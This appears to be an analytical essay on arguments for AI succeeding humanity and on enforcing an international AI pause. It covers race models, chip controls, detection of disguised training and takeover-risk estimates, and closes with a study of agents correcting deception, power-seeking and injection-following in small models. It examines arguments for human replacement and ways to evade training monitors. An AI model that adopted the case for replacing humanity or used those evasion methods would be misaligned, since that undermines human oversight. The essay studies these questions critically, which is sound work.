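In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec predicted a "postbiological" world in which humanity's artificial offspring had taken its place. People inherit culture as well as DNA, but culture has so far needed human bodies to maintain it. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next without people. Moravec welcomed this, partly because minds, unlike evolution, can choose distant goals and pursue them. He also regretted that when people die, their genes usually survive in their relatives, while much of what they have learned is lost.

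Hanson goes further and calls future human-level AIs "literally our descendants". He defines genes as the parts of a person that code for her behaviour and that of her descendants, and says these are mostly cultural in people today. Developers are giving AIs human tendencies such as love, humour and respect for law, and AIs will tend to pass these on to the AIs they build. Natural selection favours instincts that make people support their descendants, even very different ones. Hanson concludes that fighting AIs because they are strange is a "huge evolutionary mistake".

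The blog post *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) rejects this argument as a basic confusion. Hanson's definition is so broad that it would count a teacher's pupils as her descendants, and a conqueror who adopted his victims' culture as a descendant of his victims. Natural selection also has no moral authority, since it favours whatever reproduces, including parasites. People can therefore care about their children without caring about everything that carries part of their culture.

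Hanson replies to the fear of rivalry by comparing AIs to people who leave Earth. He argues that it would be a mistake to forbid emigration just because the emigrants' descendants might one day outnumber those who stayed. But he admits that hostility might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to fare badly in space. Many people today could have the same reason to oppose AI, since AIs would compete with their children, who would still be human.

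Sutton sees the arrival of designed minds as a major stage in the history of the universe, comparable to the appearance of stars, planets and life. People and other animals can reproduce without understanding how their minds work, whereas designers could understand an artificial mind and deliberately improve it. He thinks people can choose whether to regard AIs as offspring and take pride in them, or as strangers and feel horror. Pride is an attractive attitude towards successors that turn out well, but it gives no reason to expect that they will. Sutton's contrast between design and reproduction also requires designers to understand the minds they make, and developers do not yet understand their AI systems that well.

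### Shiller's argument for replacement

Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), makes the most explicit case for human extinction. He argues from four premises that people should arrange for machines to replace them, but he does not predict that this will happen.

1. People will be able to create artificial minds with every morally relevant trait they choose, including consciousness.
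2. They will be able to leave out human failings such as cruelty, prejudice and ageing.
3. If people can greatly improve the lives of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who those future beings are. Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.
4. Artificial creatures could live much better than humans on the same resources, and humans could make way for them in relative comfort.

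Shiller argues that once we can create artificial creatures with better lives than ours, humanity should engineer its own extinction and leave them its resources. He rules out force and suicide, and suggests that people could have artificial children instead of biological ones, or that each human generation could be much smaller than the last. He leaves open whether replacement is a duty, but calls it the "good and decent" thing to do.

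Shiller assumes that artificial minds can be conscious and argues for this only briefly. If artificial parts could do everything that neurons do, a machine that combined them properly should act like a person. We attribute experience to animals because they behave like us as a result of similar processes, and we could attribute it to the machine for the same reason. The argument is much weaker for today's language models, which learn to imitate human text and work very differently from brains. Chesterman thinks no existing system shows evidence of consciousness.

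Replacing humanity with artificial creatures could be catastrophic if they turned out not to be conscious. Suppose they would produce twenty times as much well-being as humanity if they were conscious, and none if they were not. Someone who only multiplied well-being by probability would support replacement if the chance that the creatures were conscious was above 5%. At 6%, she would accept a 94% chance of leaving nobody to enjoy anything. Shiller can reply that people should wait for better evidence, since his argument applies only once suitable successors exist. But he also accepts that people might never be able to find out whether the successors are conscious, and considers this a very reasonable ground for scepticism.

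The second premise, that artificial successors would have better values, requires designers to be able to choose a mind's character. Present training methods do not give them that control, and greater intelligence would not make up for the lack of it, because a system can become better at achieving its goals without acquiring better ones. The successors Shiller describes would be caring and wise because their makers had learned how to make them so. Anyone who accepts his argument therefore has a reason to solve alignment before building them.

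In an interview with Sutton, Patel pointed out that Nazis were human, so kinship alone would not reassure anyone about handing over power to a future generation. Sutton replied that humanity's record is poor, that most people already have little influence over the world, and that people should not feel entitled to control the distant future. Patel thought AIs should still learn to be honest and to refuse to do harm, as children do, even without agreement on universal values. Sutton partly agreed, but he expected AIs, like children, to develop values that seem strange to their parents.

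**Future generations.** Shiller supports the third premise by comparing it with a principle many people accept, that a generation should not greatly harm later ones for a small benefit. But policies change who is born. If a generation pollutes the planet, the people who suffer may owe their existence to the decisions that caused the pollution, so they can't complain that they would otherwise have been better off. The wrong must then be choosing a future with worse lives over one with better lives. Shiller sees no good reason to think that people should avoid making the future worse but have no reason to make it better.

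A critic could base the duty on a minimum standard instead. Perhaps each generation owes the next a decent life, but not the best life any possible being could have. This would make severe pollution wrong without supporting human extinction. Shiller could ask why a duty to improve lives should stop at that level, especially if further improvement required little sacrifice. The critic would then need to defend the minimum, but she would have a way to separate the two principles.

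Shiller expects the last humans to have the company of other people and their artificial children, so they need not die lonely or in despair. He also argues that humans use much land and food that more efficient creatures could put to better use.

- *Imperfection makes life valuable.* Shiller agrees that overcoming obstacles can make a life better, but doubts that evolution gave humans exactly the right ones. Designers could give artificial creatures more useful limitations.
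- *People could improve themselves.* He thinks it would be easier to design new minds than to repair bodies and brains, and improved humans would still need more resources.
- *Humans add to the world's diversity.* Artificial creatures could vary much more than people do. If the human species has special value, he would allow small communities to survive.

The case for human extinction is weaker if a few humans could remain, because the disagreement is then about how many there should be and how much they should receive. People could also keep Earth and let artificial creatures settle other planets. Extinction has a clear advantage only if the resources humans use would make a substantial difference to the machines, which becomes less likely as machines gain access to space.

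Shiller adds in a note that a stronger thesis is about as plausible, namely that people should eradicate all animal life on Earth, because animals suffer greatly in the wild, and give their resources to artificial creatures. Many readers will treat this as a reason to reject his premises. Shiller accepts that readers may respond to his main argument in the same way and use it as a refutation of one of its assumptions.

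### Is attachment to humanity a prejudice?

Shiller thinks people's attachment to their own species resembles bias in favour of their own sex or race. But partiality is not always prejudice. A father can love his daughter without believing she is better than other children, and he would not exchange her for a happier child.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have reason to preserve existing valuable things, even when somewhat better replacements are available. Someone who loves an old painting has a reason to keep it beyond the pleasure that paintings give. On this view, humanity's languages, friendships and traditions deserve protection for their own sake. Shiller is imagining successors that are much better, and Cohen's argument does not imply that people should preserve humanity whatever the alternative. But it does imply that comparing the well-being of humans and their successors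 is not enough to decide whether to accept the replacement.

Bernard Williams, in *The Human Prejudice* (2006), defended loyalty to humanity more directly. He imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who concluded that the world would be better without people. He thought a human who sided with them would have misunderstood her own position, because moral reasons are part of human life and don't come from the point of view of the universe. Sutton recommends taking that point of view, which Williams denied exists. Supporters of succession can answer that people once defended narrower loyalties in the same way, and that a conscious machine would have interests of its own.

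In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, John Danaher uses attachment as an argument for creating successors. Much of what people do matters to them partly because they expect others to live after them. Cancer researchers, for example, would have less reason to work if everyone were going to die soon after them. Danaher argues that artificial offspring could provide this "collective afterlife" and so make human lives more meaningful. This is a good reason to prefer artificial descendants to none, but it does not show that people should choose them over human ones.

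Both sides offer psychological explanations for their opponents' views. Hanson attributes the fear of AI to an instinctive hostility towards strangers. Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, expects ideologies in favour of humanity's replacement to spread because they relieve the distress of thinking about AI's dangers. Either could be right about why some people hold these views, but that would not make the views false.

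### Peaceful, chosen and violent succession

None of these writers recommends killing people to make room for machines, but they differ on what limits to set. Moravec expected robot companies to produce so much wealth that governments could tax them and pay everyone a lifelong pension. According to Platt, Moravec wanted laws and police measures to restrain rogue companies, but admitted that the arrangement was unstable. Machines in space might escape these controls if the company that owned them went bankrupt. Moravec called such machines "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife" and expected their civilisation to absorb Earth eventually.

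Daniel Faggella, a writer and entrepreneur who discusses succession with Robert Wright in *AI After Us*, sets a stricter standard for AI successors. He describes a "worthy successor" as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly prefer it to determine the future of life. It would have to be conscious, so that its existence could matter to it. It would also have to keep developing new abilities and forms of value, which Faggella calls autopoiesis. A machine that killed everyone to maximise one fixed goal would probably fail the second test, and if it felt nothing it would fail both.

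| Writer | Path to succession | What he would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Robots support people until machines outgrow human control | Rogue robot companies on Earth |
| Hanson | AIs inherit human culture and build their own successors | Permanent control over AIs' minds |
| Sutton | Designed minds gradually gain resources and power | Changes that someone imposes on people |
| Shiller | Later generations are increasingly artificial | Force, suicide, or a ban on having biological children |
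| Faggella | A proven successor takes over | A successor without consciousness or the capacity to keep developing |

Succession can be peaceful without people having chosen it. A participant in the debate over *Alignment and succession* points out that humans could gradually lose power without anyone violating their property rights. Suppose an AI could own property, started with $1 million, and earned 5% a year after inflation. If it spent nothing, it would have about $130 million after a century. Meanwhile, most people would need to spend money on food and housing, and might have lost their wages to automation. AIs could end up owning most of the economy through lawful transactions, without people ever deciding to let them.

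Sutton's condition that change be voluntary would rule out an armed takeover, but it is less clear whether it would rule out the economic displacement of people by machines. Each employer might freely hire machines and each customer might freely buy what the machines produce, but few would call the whole process voluntary if it left people unable to earn a living or influence their governments. Someone who takes his condition seriously may therefore have to support public limits on what AIs can own, even though Sutton opposes central control.

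### The policies that follow

Sutton wants AIs and humans to cooperate with as little central restriction as possible and without an authority that controls what everyone may build. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports his warning that many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control, which could become authoritarian. In *The future of AI* (2026), he urges people to embrace AI with courage, pride and a sense of adventure. This policy works best if many AIs have roughly equal power and each has reason to cooperate. If one system could overpower the rest, people would have given up the means to stop it.

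People who oppose restrictions on AI can still disagree about what people owe to AIs that already exist. Sutton also argues that it would be unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* Someone who agrees might want AIs to have legal personality, which Chesterman says can be granted for two reasons. Legislators give it to companies because it is useful for them to own property and make contracts, while human beings have it because they matter in themselves. He thinks neither reason is sufficient for AI yet. If a driverless car were legally responsible for its accidents, for example, its manufacturer could tell victims to seek compensation from a car that owned nothing.

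Chesterman describes several options short of full legal personality. A country could reserve it for humans and their institutions, or prohibit self-aware and self-replicating machines. It could let an AI act for a human in limited areas such as trading, while the human remained liable. An international charter could prevent countries from making conflicting rules. He would not give AIs legal personality now but would leave the possibility open if they showed sustained consciousness, empathy and accountability. A supporter of succession might object that AIs with no rights could suffer for years before courts recognised the evidence. Protection from cruelty would address that concern without giving AIs property or political power.

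Faggella wants people to evaluate their successors before handing over control. This would require tests of consciousness, values and the capacity to keep developing, and researchers cannot yet perform these reliably on a system that may imitate the expected answers. It would also take time, and he told *Wired* in 2025 that his group was, if anything, advocating slower AI progress. He hopes machines will eventually inherit the future, but his immediate policy is closer to pacing AI development than to Sutton's opposition to central control.

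## Whether a slowdown could be enforced

People who want more time before superintelligence need a slowdown that rivals cannot secretly evade. Amodei considers a halt infeasible, and the founders of Mechanize expect competition to defeat any permanent restriction. One reason for doubt is that each government might gain by racing regardless of what its rival did. Another is that governments that wanted to stop might be unable to check on each other.

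### The race as a game

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two governments, a frontrunner and a laggard, that each choose once between racing and pausing. Racing is faster than pausing, but a government that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system. Pausing avoids that risk.

Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a rival whose system is safe is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. At 0 the loser does as well as the winner, and at 1 the winner takes everything. If the winner loses control, both governments suffer a cost *C*. A government whose chance of winning is *p* therefore expects

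*p* × (*s* − (1 − *s*) × *C*) + (1 − *p*) × (*r* × (1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*) × *C*)

where *s* is the chance that its own system would be safe and *r* is the chance that its rival's would be. Each is 0.85 for a government that races and 1 for one that pauses.

The last variable, σ, measures how hard it is to predict which side will win the race. It is meant to capture uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in the equations one side always wins. When σ is low, a side that is slightly faster is almost certain to win.

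Suppose the two governments are equally capable, the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to 82%. The formula then gives one government these payoffs:

| Cost of losing control (*C*) | Both pause | Only this government races | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
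| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

At a cost of 1, each government does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 0.28 each, although both would get 0.50 by pausing. At a cost of 3, a mutual pause is stable because either government would lose by breaking it, but a mutual race is also stable because neither wants to pause alone. At a cost of 10, each government would pause even if its rival raced. The mutual pause becomes stable at a cost of about 1.6, and the mutual race stops being stable at about 8.9.

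Between those two values, the outcome depends on how much each government trusts the other to pause. At a cost of 3, a government should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 48% likely to do the same. Inspections could therefore change its decision without changing its goals. If the prize, *W*, falls from 1 to 0.7, a mutual pause becomes stable at a cost of only 0.8.

A large lead makes agreement harder. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both sides made the same choice. At a cost of 3, the frontrunner prefers to pause, but the other side prefers to race, because racing while the frontrunner pauses raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. By this reasoning, China, which is behind, would be harder to persuade than the United States.

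Whether governments would pause depends on how dangerous their leaders believe superintelligence to be. Roussel and colleagues argue that this concern is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the new government safety institutes. None of these required a government to give up any capability, so they are weak evidence that leaders would accept a pause. The model also assumes that a government that pauses can still build superintelligence later with no risk, which makes pausing look better than it would if the extra safety work failed.

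Companies face similar incentives. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that every week of restraint gives rivals time to win customers, investors and researchers. Since 2025 OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them, and Anthropic's revised policy also makes some safeguards depend on what its rivals do. A government can change these incentives at home. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, for example, suggests that the government could temporarily require companies to spend all their computing power on running models for customers. However, the government cannot impose that rule on foreign rivals.

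### Time to answer a secret advance

An agreement deters cheating only if each government can discover a secret project and respond before it succeeds. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how the time available to do this changes during a pause.

In his main example, the follower is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from methods that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy as it catches up, so it needs 12 months to close the gap. This gives the leader a little room to pause alone.

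A pause agreement becomes harder to enforce over time if both countries' stocks of chips keep growing. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A follower that broke the agreement at the start would need 12 months to catch up, but one that broke it after two years would need only 5.7 months. As this warning time shrinks, each government must pay for more monitoring. After 18.9 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to at least one of them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

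These dates come from assumed costs and benefits, so they illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts of when a treaty would collapse. They still pose a problem for the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which includes a pause from 2035 to 2040. A five-year pause would need either much cheaper monitoring or a way to stop the growth in computing power, which shortens the warning time.

Governments would also have more warning if they paused earlier. *AI breakout time* argues that because each model speeds up work on the next, the last fifth of the way to dangerous capabilities will take less time than the fifth before it. A pause may therefore be harder to enforce if a government waits for clearer evidence of danger.

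### Chips as a point of control

Very few companies can make the equipment for advanced AI chips. Three researchers who helped develop a proposal for chip controls explain in Mint that only the Dutch firm ASML sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Each machine needs mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss, and ships in containers that fill 20 trucks and three cargo planes. A few governments could therefore greatly limit the supply of new chips.

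AI chips also depend on two other scarce inputs, high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to processors. According to *Measured from the feed* (2026), the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90% of the world's supply of these inputs in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. Limits on packaging and memory would therefore fall mostly on AI, while limits on advanced processors would also affect phones and ordinary computers.

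China has not built the whole supply chain at home, but it does not depend entirely on foreign chips. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* reports that Zhipu's GLM-5, which has strong coding abilities, relies only on Chinese chips. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that if China or the United States openly refused to stop, other countries could slow that country down a lot but would find it much harder to impose a pause.

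*The Closing Window* (2026) points out that chips already sold are harder to control than new ones. American export controls apply to sales and do not track where chips end up. *5G CATS* (2026) describes the arrest on 1 October 2026 of a California server dealer, whom prosecutors accuse of sending more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Nvidia chips worth about $1 billion, equivalent to about 32,000 H100s at 2025 prices, reportedly reached restricted destinations in three months of 2025.

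### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper on a "hardwired" pause. They want to use the concentrated chip supply chain to replace chips that can train frontier models with chips that cannot.

The proposal relies on the difference between training and inference. During inference, a chip runs a user's request through a finished model to produce an answer. During training, the chip must also calculate how to adjust the model's weights and store the new values. A chip designed without the operations for those extra steps can answer questions efficiently but is of little use for building a better model.

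1. **End production of training chips.** Governments would stop manufacturers from making chips that can train frontier models, and would control lithography machines and critical materials so that nobody could build a secret factory.
2. **Make inference-only chips.** These would run only approved models. Some manufacturers could build a model's weights directly into the circuits. Such chips already exist, but they lose value whenever a better model appears, so a pause would make them a better investment.
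3. **Register and retire the old stock.** Owners would declare their existing chips, and inspectors would check that nobody used them for prohibited training. As inference-only chips became available, owners would phase out the old ones.

People could keep using AI, and businesses could find new uses for it. The researchers would also allow internationally governed "scientific preserves", where people could use training chips for declared research. They concede in Mint that companies with approved models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stopped them.

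The proposal would slow the timeline in Gan's model, because the supply of training chips would shrink instead of doubling every six months. But the benefit would grow gradually, because most chips could still train models in the first years, and governments would have to rely on inspections during that time.

Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and co-author, told Nautilus that the pause might last ten years. The Mint article estimates a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

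### Better algorithms

That condition is very important. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. The table shows how many chips of the same kind someone would need to repeat that run in the same time if the computation needed fell threefold each year, which is the MIRI draft's figure, or more slowly.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Chips after five years | Chips after ten years |
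|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 400 | 2 |
| Twofold | 3,100 | 100 |
| 1.5-fold | 13,000 | 1,700 |
| 1.2-fold | 40,000 | 16,000 |

Repeating the run would only match a model that already exists. But even if a dangerous system needed ten times as much computation, fewer than 20 chips would be enough after a decade in which algorithms became three times as efficient each year, and no inspector could reliably find so few. A ten-year pause therefore seems plausible only if algorithms improve much more slowly than they have recently.

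A shortage of training chips should also slow research into new AI methods, because researchers test many ideas on large clusters and some improvements work only at large scale. But approved models could keep helping researchers invent new methods, and people could test some of those methods on small models. Governments could also restrict the research itself, as the MIRI researchers propose.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says that developers can improve models through better design and more efficient inference, without using much more computing power. Inference-only chips would not prevent all such gains, because a company could connect an approved model to better software or let it run longer on each problem.

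### Hidden chips and spread-out training

Krueger (2026) reports in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that he and his co-authors expect governments to be able to locate more than 99.9% of existing chips. Fithian's reason is that companies record expensive equipment for tax and accounting. These records would help a government find chips that private owners had bought legally, but they would be much less help in finding chips that the government itself wanted to hide.

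Even one chip in a thousand could eventually matter. If ten million suitable chips existed, that would be 10,000 chips. With threefold gains a year, they could repeat the Astra run after about two years of the pause and complete a run ten times larger after about four.

A developer might also cheat by training a model in a registered data centre while claiming to serve customers. During ordinary training, thousands of chips work in step and then exchange results, so their electricity use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), a meter outside the chips picked up this rhythm, and a statistical test caught most disguised runs within a day. Varying the amount of real work in each round made the method less reliable.

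Proving that a data centre does only inference is harder. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* proposes three ways to do it: account for more than 95% of the computation, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or recompute outputs so thoroughly that almost no hidden data could leave with them. Its author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards.

Inspectors could start without such tools. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests placing American and Chinese inspectors inside frontier companies, with access to buildings, work logs and internal messages. That would make cheating at a known company difficult, but finding an undeclared laboratory would still require intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

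Developers might instead spread a training run across many small sites. This is difficult today because the chips must exchange so much data, but better methods could reduce the traffic. The best reply is that dispersal makes chips harder to find but doesn't reduce the number needed. A developer using a thousand sites with 100 chips each would still have to obtain 100,000 chips.

### Theft and overhang

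Someone who stole a frontier model's weights would skip the training and could erase the leader's advantage in a day. Krueger responds that inference-only chips would be useless for building the next model even if someone stole them or smuggled them abroad. That protects against chip theft, but a thief could still run stolen weights on older hardware or try to improve them with a hidden cluster.

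Computing power that builds up during a pause could cause a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends, a danger known as overhang. If computing power kept doubling every six months, developers would have about a thousand times as much after a five-year pause as they had at the start. They could then advance several generations at once, leaving people little time to learn from the intermediate systems. This is a strong objection to a pause that limits training but lets the stock of training chips grow.

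The hardwired pause would avoid most of that overhang because few training chips would be left when it ended, and factories would need time to start making them again. Researchers could still develop better methods on paper, and the first developer with enough chips could try them all at once. Governments could reduce this danger by raising the limits in stages, if the agreement lasted long enough.

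The researchers expect repeated dealings to discourage cheating, because a country that breaks the agreement might gain for a while but would lose the benefits of later cooperation. The argument is good for trade, where countries expect to deal with one another for decades. It is less convincing if a country that cheats expects superintelligence to make it so powerful that nobody could retaliate.

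### Three precedents

In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California the following February. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the estimated danger. In 1976 the American government turned this approach into rules for the research it funded, and it relaxed them within a few years as the experiments proved safer than expected.

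Scientists widely respected the original moratorium, which lasted only months. The field was small, few companies yet stood to lose much money, and researchers depended on public funders who could enforce the later rules. A short pause by AI researchers might have worked similarly when the field was mostly academic, but today companies have invested enormous sums in frontier models, and states see these models as a source of power.

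Nuclear arms control worked between rivals with much more at stake. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers and agreed not to interfere with the satellites that each used to count them. Their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles added on-site inspections and led them to destroy 2,692 missiles. These agreements held for years because launchers were large and countable, and because a few hidden missiles would hardly have changed the balance between two huge arsenals. But the United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it.

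The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* objects that American protection did more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty to keep allies from building nuclear weapons. That may be right, but agreements could still be useful. It suggests that the United States and China would have to offer other countries security and a share in AI's benefits, in addition to setting rules.

Biological weapons are the most worrying precedent. The 1972 convention banned them but included no inspections. The Soviet Union joined, then expanded its programme behind a civilian organisation, Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992.

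The Soviet Union could hide its biological weapons programme because weapons laboratories look much like vaccine laboratories, and small buildings can hold dangerous work. Large training clusters are more like missile launchers because they are expensive, need a great deal of electricity and are hard to move. Research on algorithms, like biological weapons research, is easier to hide. Enforcing a pause would therefore be like enforcing nuclear arms control at first, and become more like enforcing the biological weapons ban as training required fewer chips.

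Political scientists Coe and Vaynman, whose work Gan discusses, argue that arms control agreements are rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself threaten a country's security. AI shares this problem, since an inspector who can confirm that a data centre trains no prohibited model may also learn military secrets. Gan's estimates leave out this risk, so the limit on an agreement could come sooner than 18.9 months.

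### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

Nautilus reported in its interview with Fithian and Holliday that both governments had refused to slow frontier development through regulation. President Trump dismissed Amodei's September appeal as a conspiracy, according to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. But the Washington Free Beacon reports that he limited the release of powerful models over the summer because of the danger of cyberattacks. Such limits do not stop a company from training a more capable model, but they show that he will restrict the industry when he sees an immediate threat.

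American voters may be moving faster. Krueger points out that 40 of the 41 ballot measures on data centres in November went against the industry, and that the Texas governor, Greg Abbott, lost to a candidate who had campaigned for a moratorium on building them. He reads this as support for a pause on AI itself, but the votes are only indirect evidence, because many people oppose data centres over electricity bills or noise. He also cites polls in which most Americans favour a pause by American companies until Congress acts. These are better evidence, although they do not measure how much voters would give up to maintain a pause.

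China called the American push for a slowdown a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Amodei wants to coordinate with China while using export controls to stop it from catching up, so Beijing could understandably see his plan as a way to preserve the American lead. If the Chinese government feared losing control of AI, it might still prefer an agreement, but it would probably want limits on both countries' computing power and a say in how inspectors enforced them.

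Official talks on AI between the American and Chinese governments go back at least to May 2024, when their representatives met in Geneva. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, rather than AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Unlike that commitment, a pause would restrict which AI systems the two countries build and require each to let the other check its compliance. In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), one expert said that slowing the race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

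Holliday thinks political will may be the hardest part of a hardwired pause, but that it could change within months if AI-enabled attacks crippled critical infrastructure. He suggests that a temporary American pause might interest China in an agreement. Governments that decided to stop in such an emergency would not have inference-only chips ready to replace existing ones, so they would have to begin with inspectors, power meters and an incomplete list of the world's chips.

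## Whether extra time would make superintelligence safer

A pause that every country obeyed would still bring no benefit if researchers could not use the time. How much they could achieve depends on how safety research advances, and people who want more time disagree about that.

Some think safety research advances mainly with time and people, because researchers need years to develop theories, repeat experiments and train students, whatever models they have. If so, governments should pause early. The knowledge gained would make every later model safer, and the models in use during the pause would still be fairly harmless.

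Others think safety research depends mainly on access to stronger models, which reveal new kinds of failure and can do some of the research themselves. Amodei, who thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Bostrom assumes a burst of safety progress once AGI exists. On this view, an early pause wastes time that would be more useful later, so developers should save the delay until just before superintelligence, when models can help as much as possible but people can still control them.

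Yudkowsky and Soares think current methods cannot make superintelligence safe, however long researchers work on them. If they are right, an extra year or two would not help, whenever it came. Their view supports a ban long enough for people to find different methods or produce more capable researchers, and a permanent ban if no method could ever work. It also supports stopping early, since further AI progress would add danger without bringing a solution closer.

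Success with present systems does not establish whether extra time would make superintelligence safer. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's models, apart from their economic and social effects, but he considers Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" for what it is trying to build.

### What a year of research might be worth

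Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates a 7% risk of AI takeover if strong international cooperation gives researchers about ten years, and 75% if almost nobody makes an effort. Intermediate plans allow one to three years, or two to nine months. The plans also differ in political will and spending, so the gap between 75% and 7% does not measure the effect of time alone. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by about ten years, from 2030 to 2040.

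Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. His model shows why that amount matters over the 18 months that the AI Futures Project expects AI to take, at full speed, to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly every cognitive task. The starting assumption, also from the AI Futures Project, is a 75% chance that people permanently lose control during that period.

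A pause in this model gives researchers time to make later systems safer, but the systems already in use remain dangerous while everyone waits. A short pause lowers the total risk if

*m* × *A* > *w*

where *m* is the share of later danger that a month of research removes, *A* is the danger still ahead, and *w* is the monthly danger from existing systems. At the start, *A* is 1.39, which corresponds to the 75% chance of disaster, and *w* is only 0.0024. A pause therefore lowers the risk even if research removes just 0.2% of later danger a month. After about month 16, a pause with the usual amount of safety research would increase the risk, because the existing systems would be very dangerous and little development would remain to protect.

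Gan's formula gives these results for a 12-month pause at the start:

| Later danger that each month of research removes | Chance of losing control |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| 0.9% | 72% |
| 4.2% | 57% |
| 8.3% | 40% |
| 16% | 17% |

Gan chose 8.3% to match the AI Futures Project's judgement that a strict safety regime would cut the risk to about 40%, so the figure is not independent evidence for that judgement. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about current methods, the top row applies and the year of waiting slightly increases the risk.

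Gan also compares starting dates for a 12-month pause in which the company moves its computing from capability research to safety research. If safety research stays equally productive and all its results carry over to later models, starting immediately is best and cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. Starting immediately is still best if the strongest models make safety research three times as productive. If half of the early knowledge also becomes obsolete, the best start moves to month nine, but waiting until then lowers the final risk only from 30% to 27%. People who want to save the pause for later therefore need to show both that stronger models speed up research and that early lessons lose their value, and their case would be stronger if early models taught researchers almost nothing about later ones.

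A regulator who does not know how productive research is cannot safely promise both low risk and a short delay. Suppose the law limits the monthly risk to about 5% and the total delay to a year. In Gan's scenario, researchers would have to halve the danger of the final system almost six times. At the productivity he assumes, that would take 17 of the 30 available months, even with all the company's computing power. If research were less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no schedule could meet both limits.

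### The automated alignment researchers

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, the company asked whether models that help build their successors could help alignment researchers just as much. Its August study gives a partly encouraging answer. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten known failures in small models:

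- agreeing with users' false beliefs
- obeying harmful requests in disguise
- following instructions hidden in data
- seeking power
- deception
- making unsupported claims
- social bias
- violating privacy
- exploiting loopholes in a task
- hiding uncertainty

Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, used it to train a model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and saw the model's score on three to five tests before trying again. Agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the evaluator rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

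For all ten failures, the top method improved the model's score on another test that the agents had not seen. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight human researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures and had up to eight hours for each idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the humans closed 20%.

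The contest favoured the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores, while the humans could not revise their ideas. The winning method was also the best of roughly 150, so luck probably explains part of its score. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. It does show that AI labour, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for the humans, can search through many methods when a reliable test identifies the good ones. The agents did as well without a human idea to start from as they did with one.

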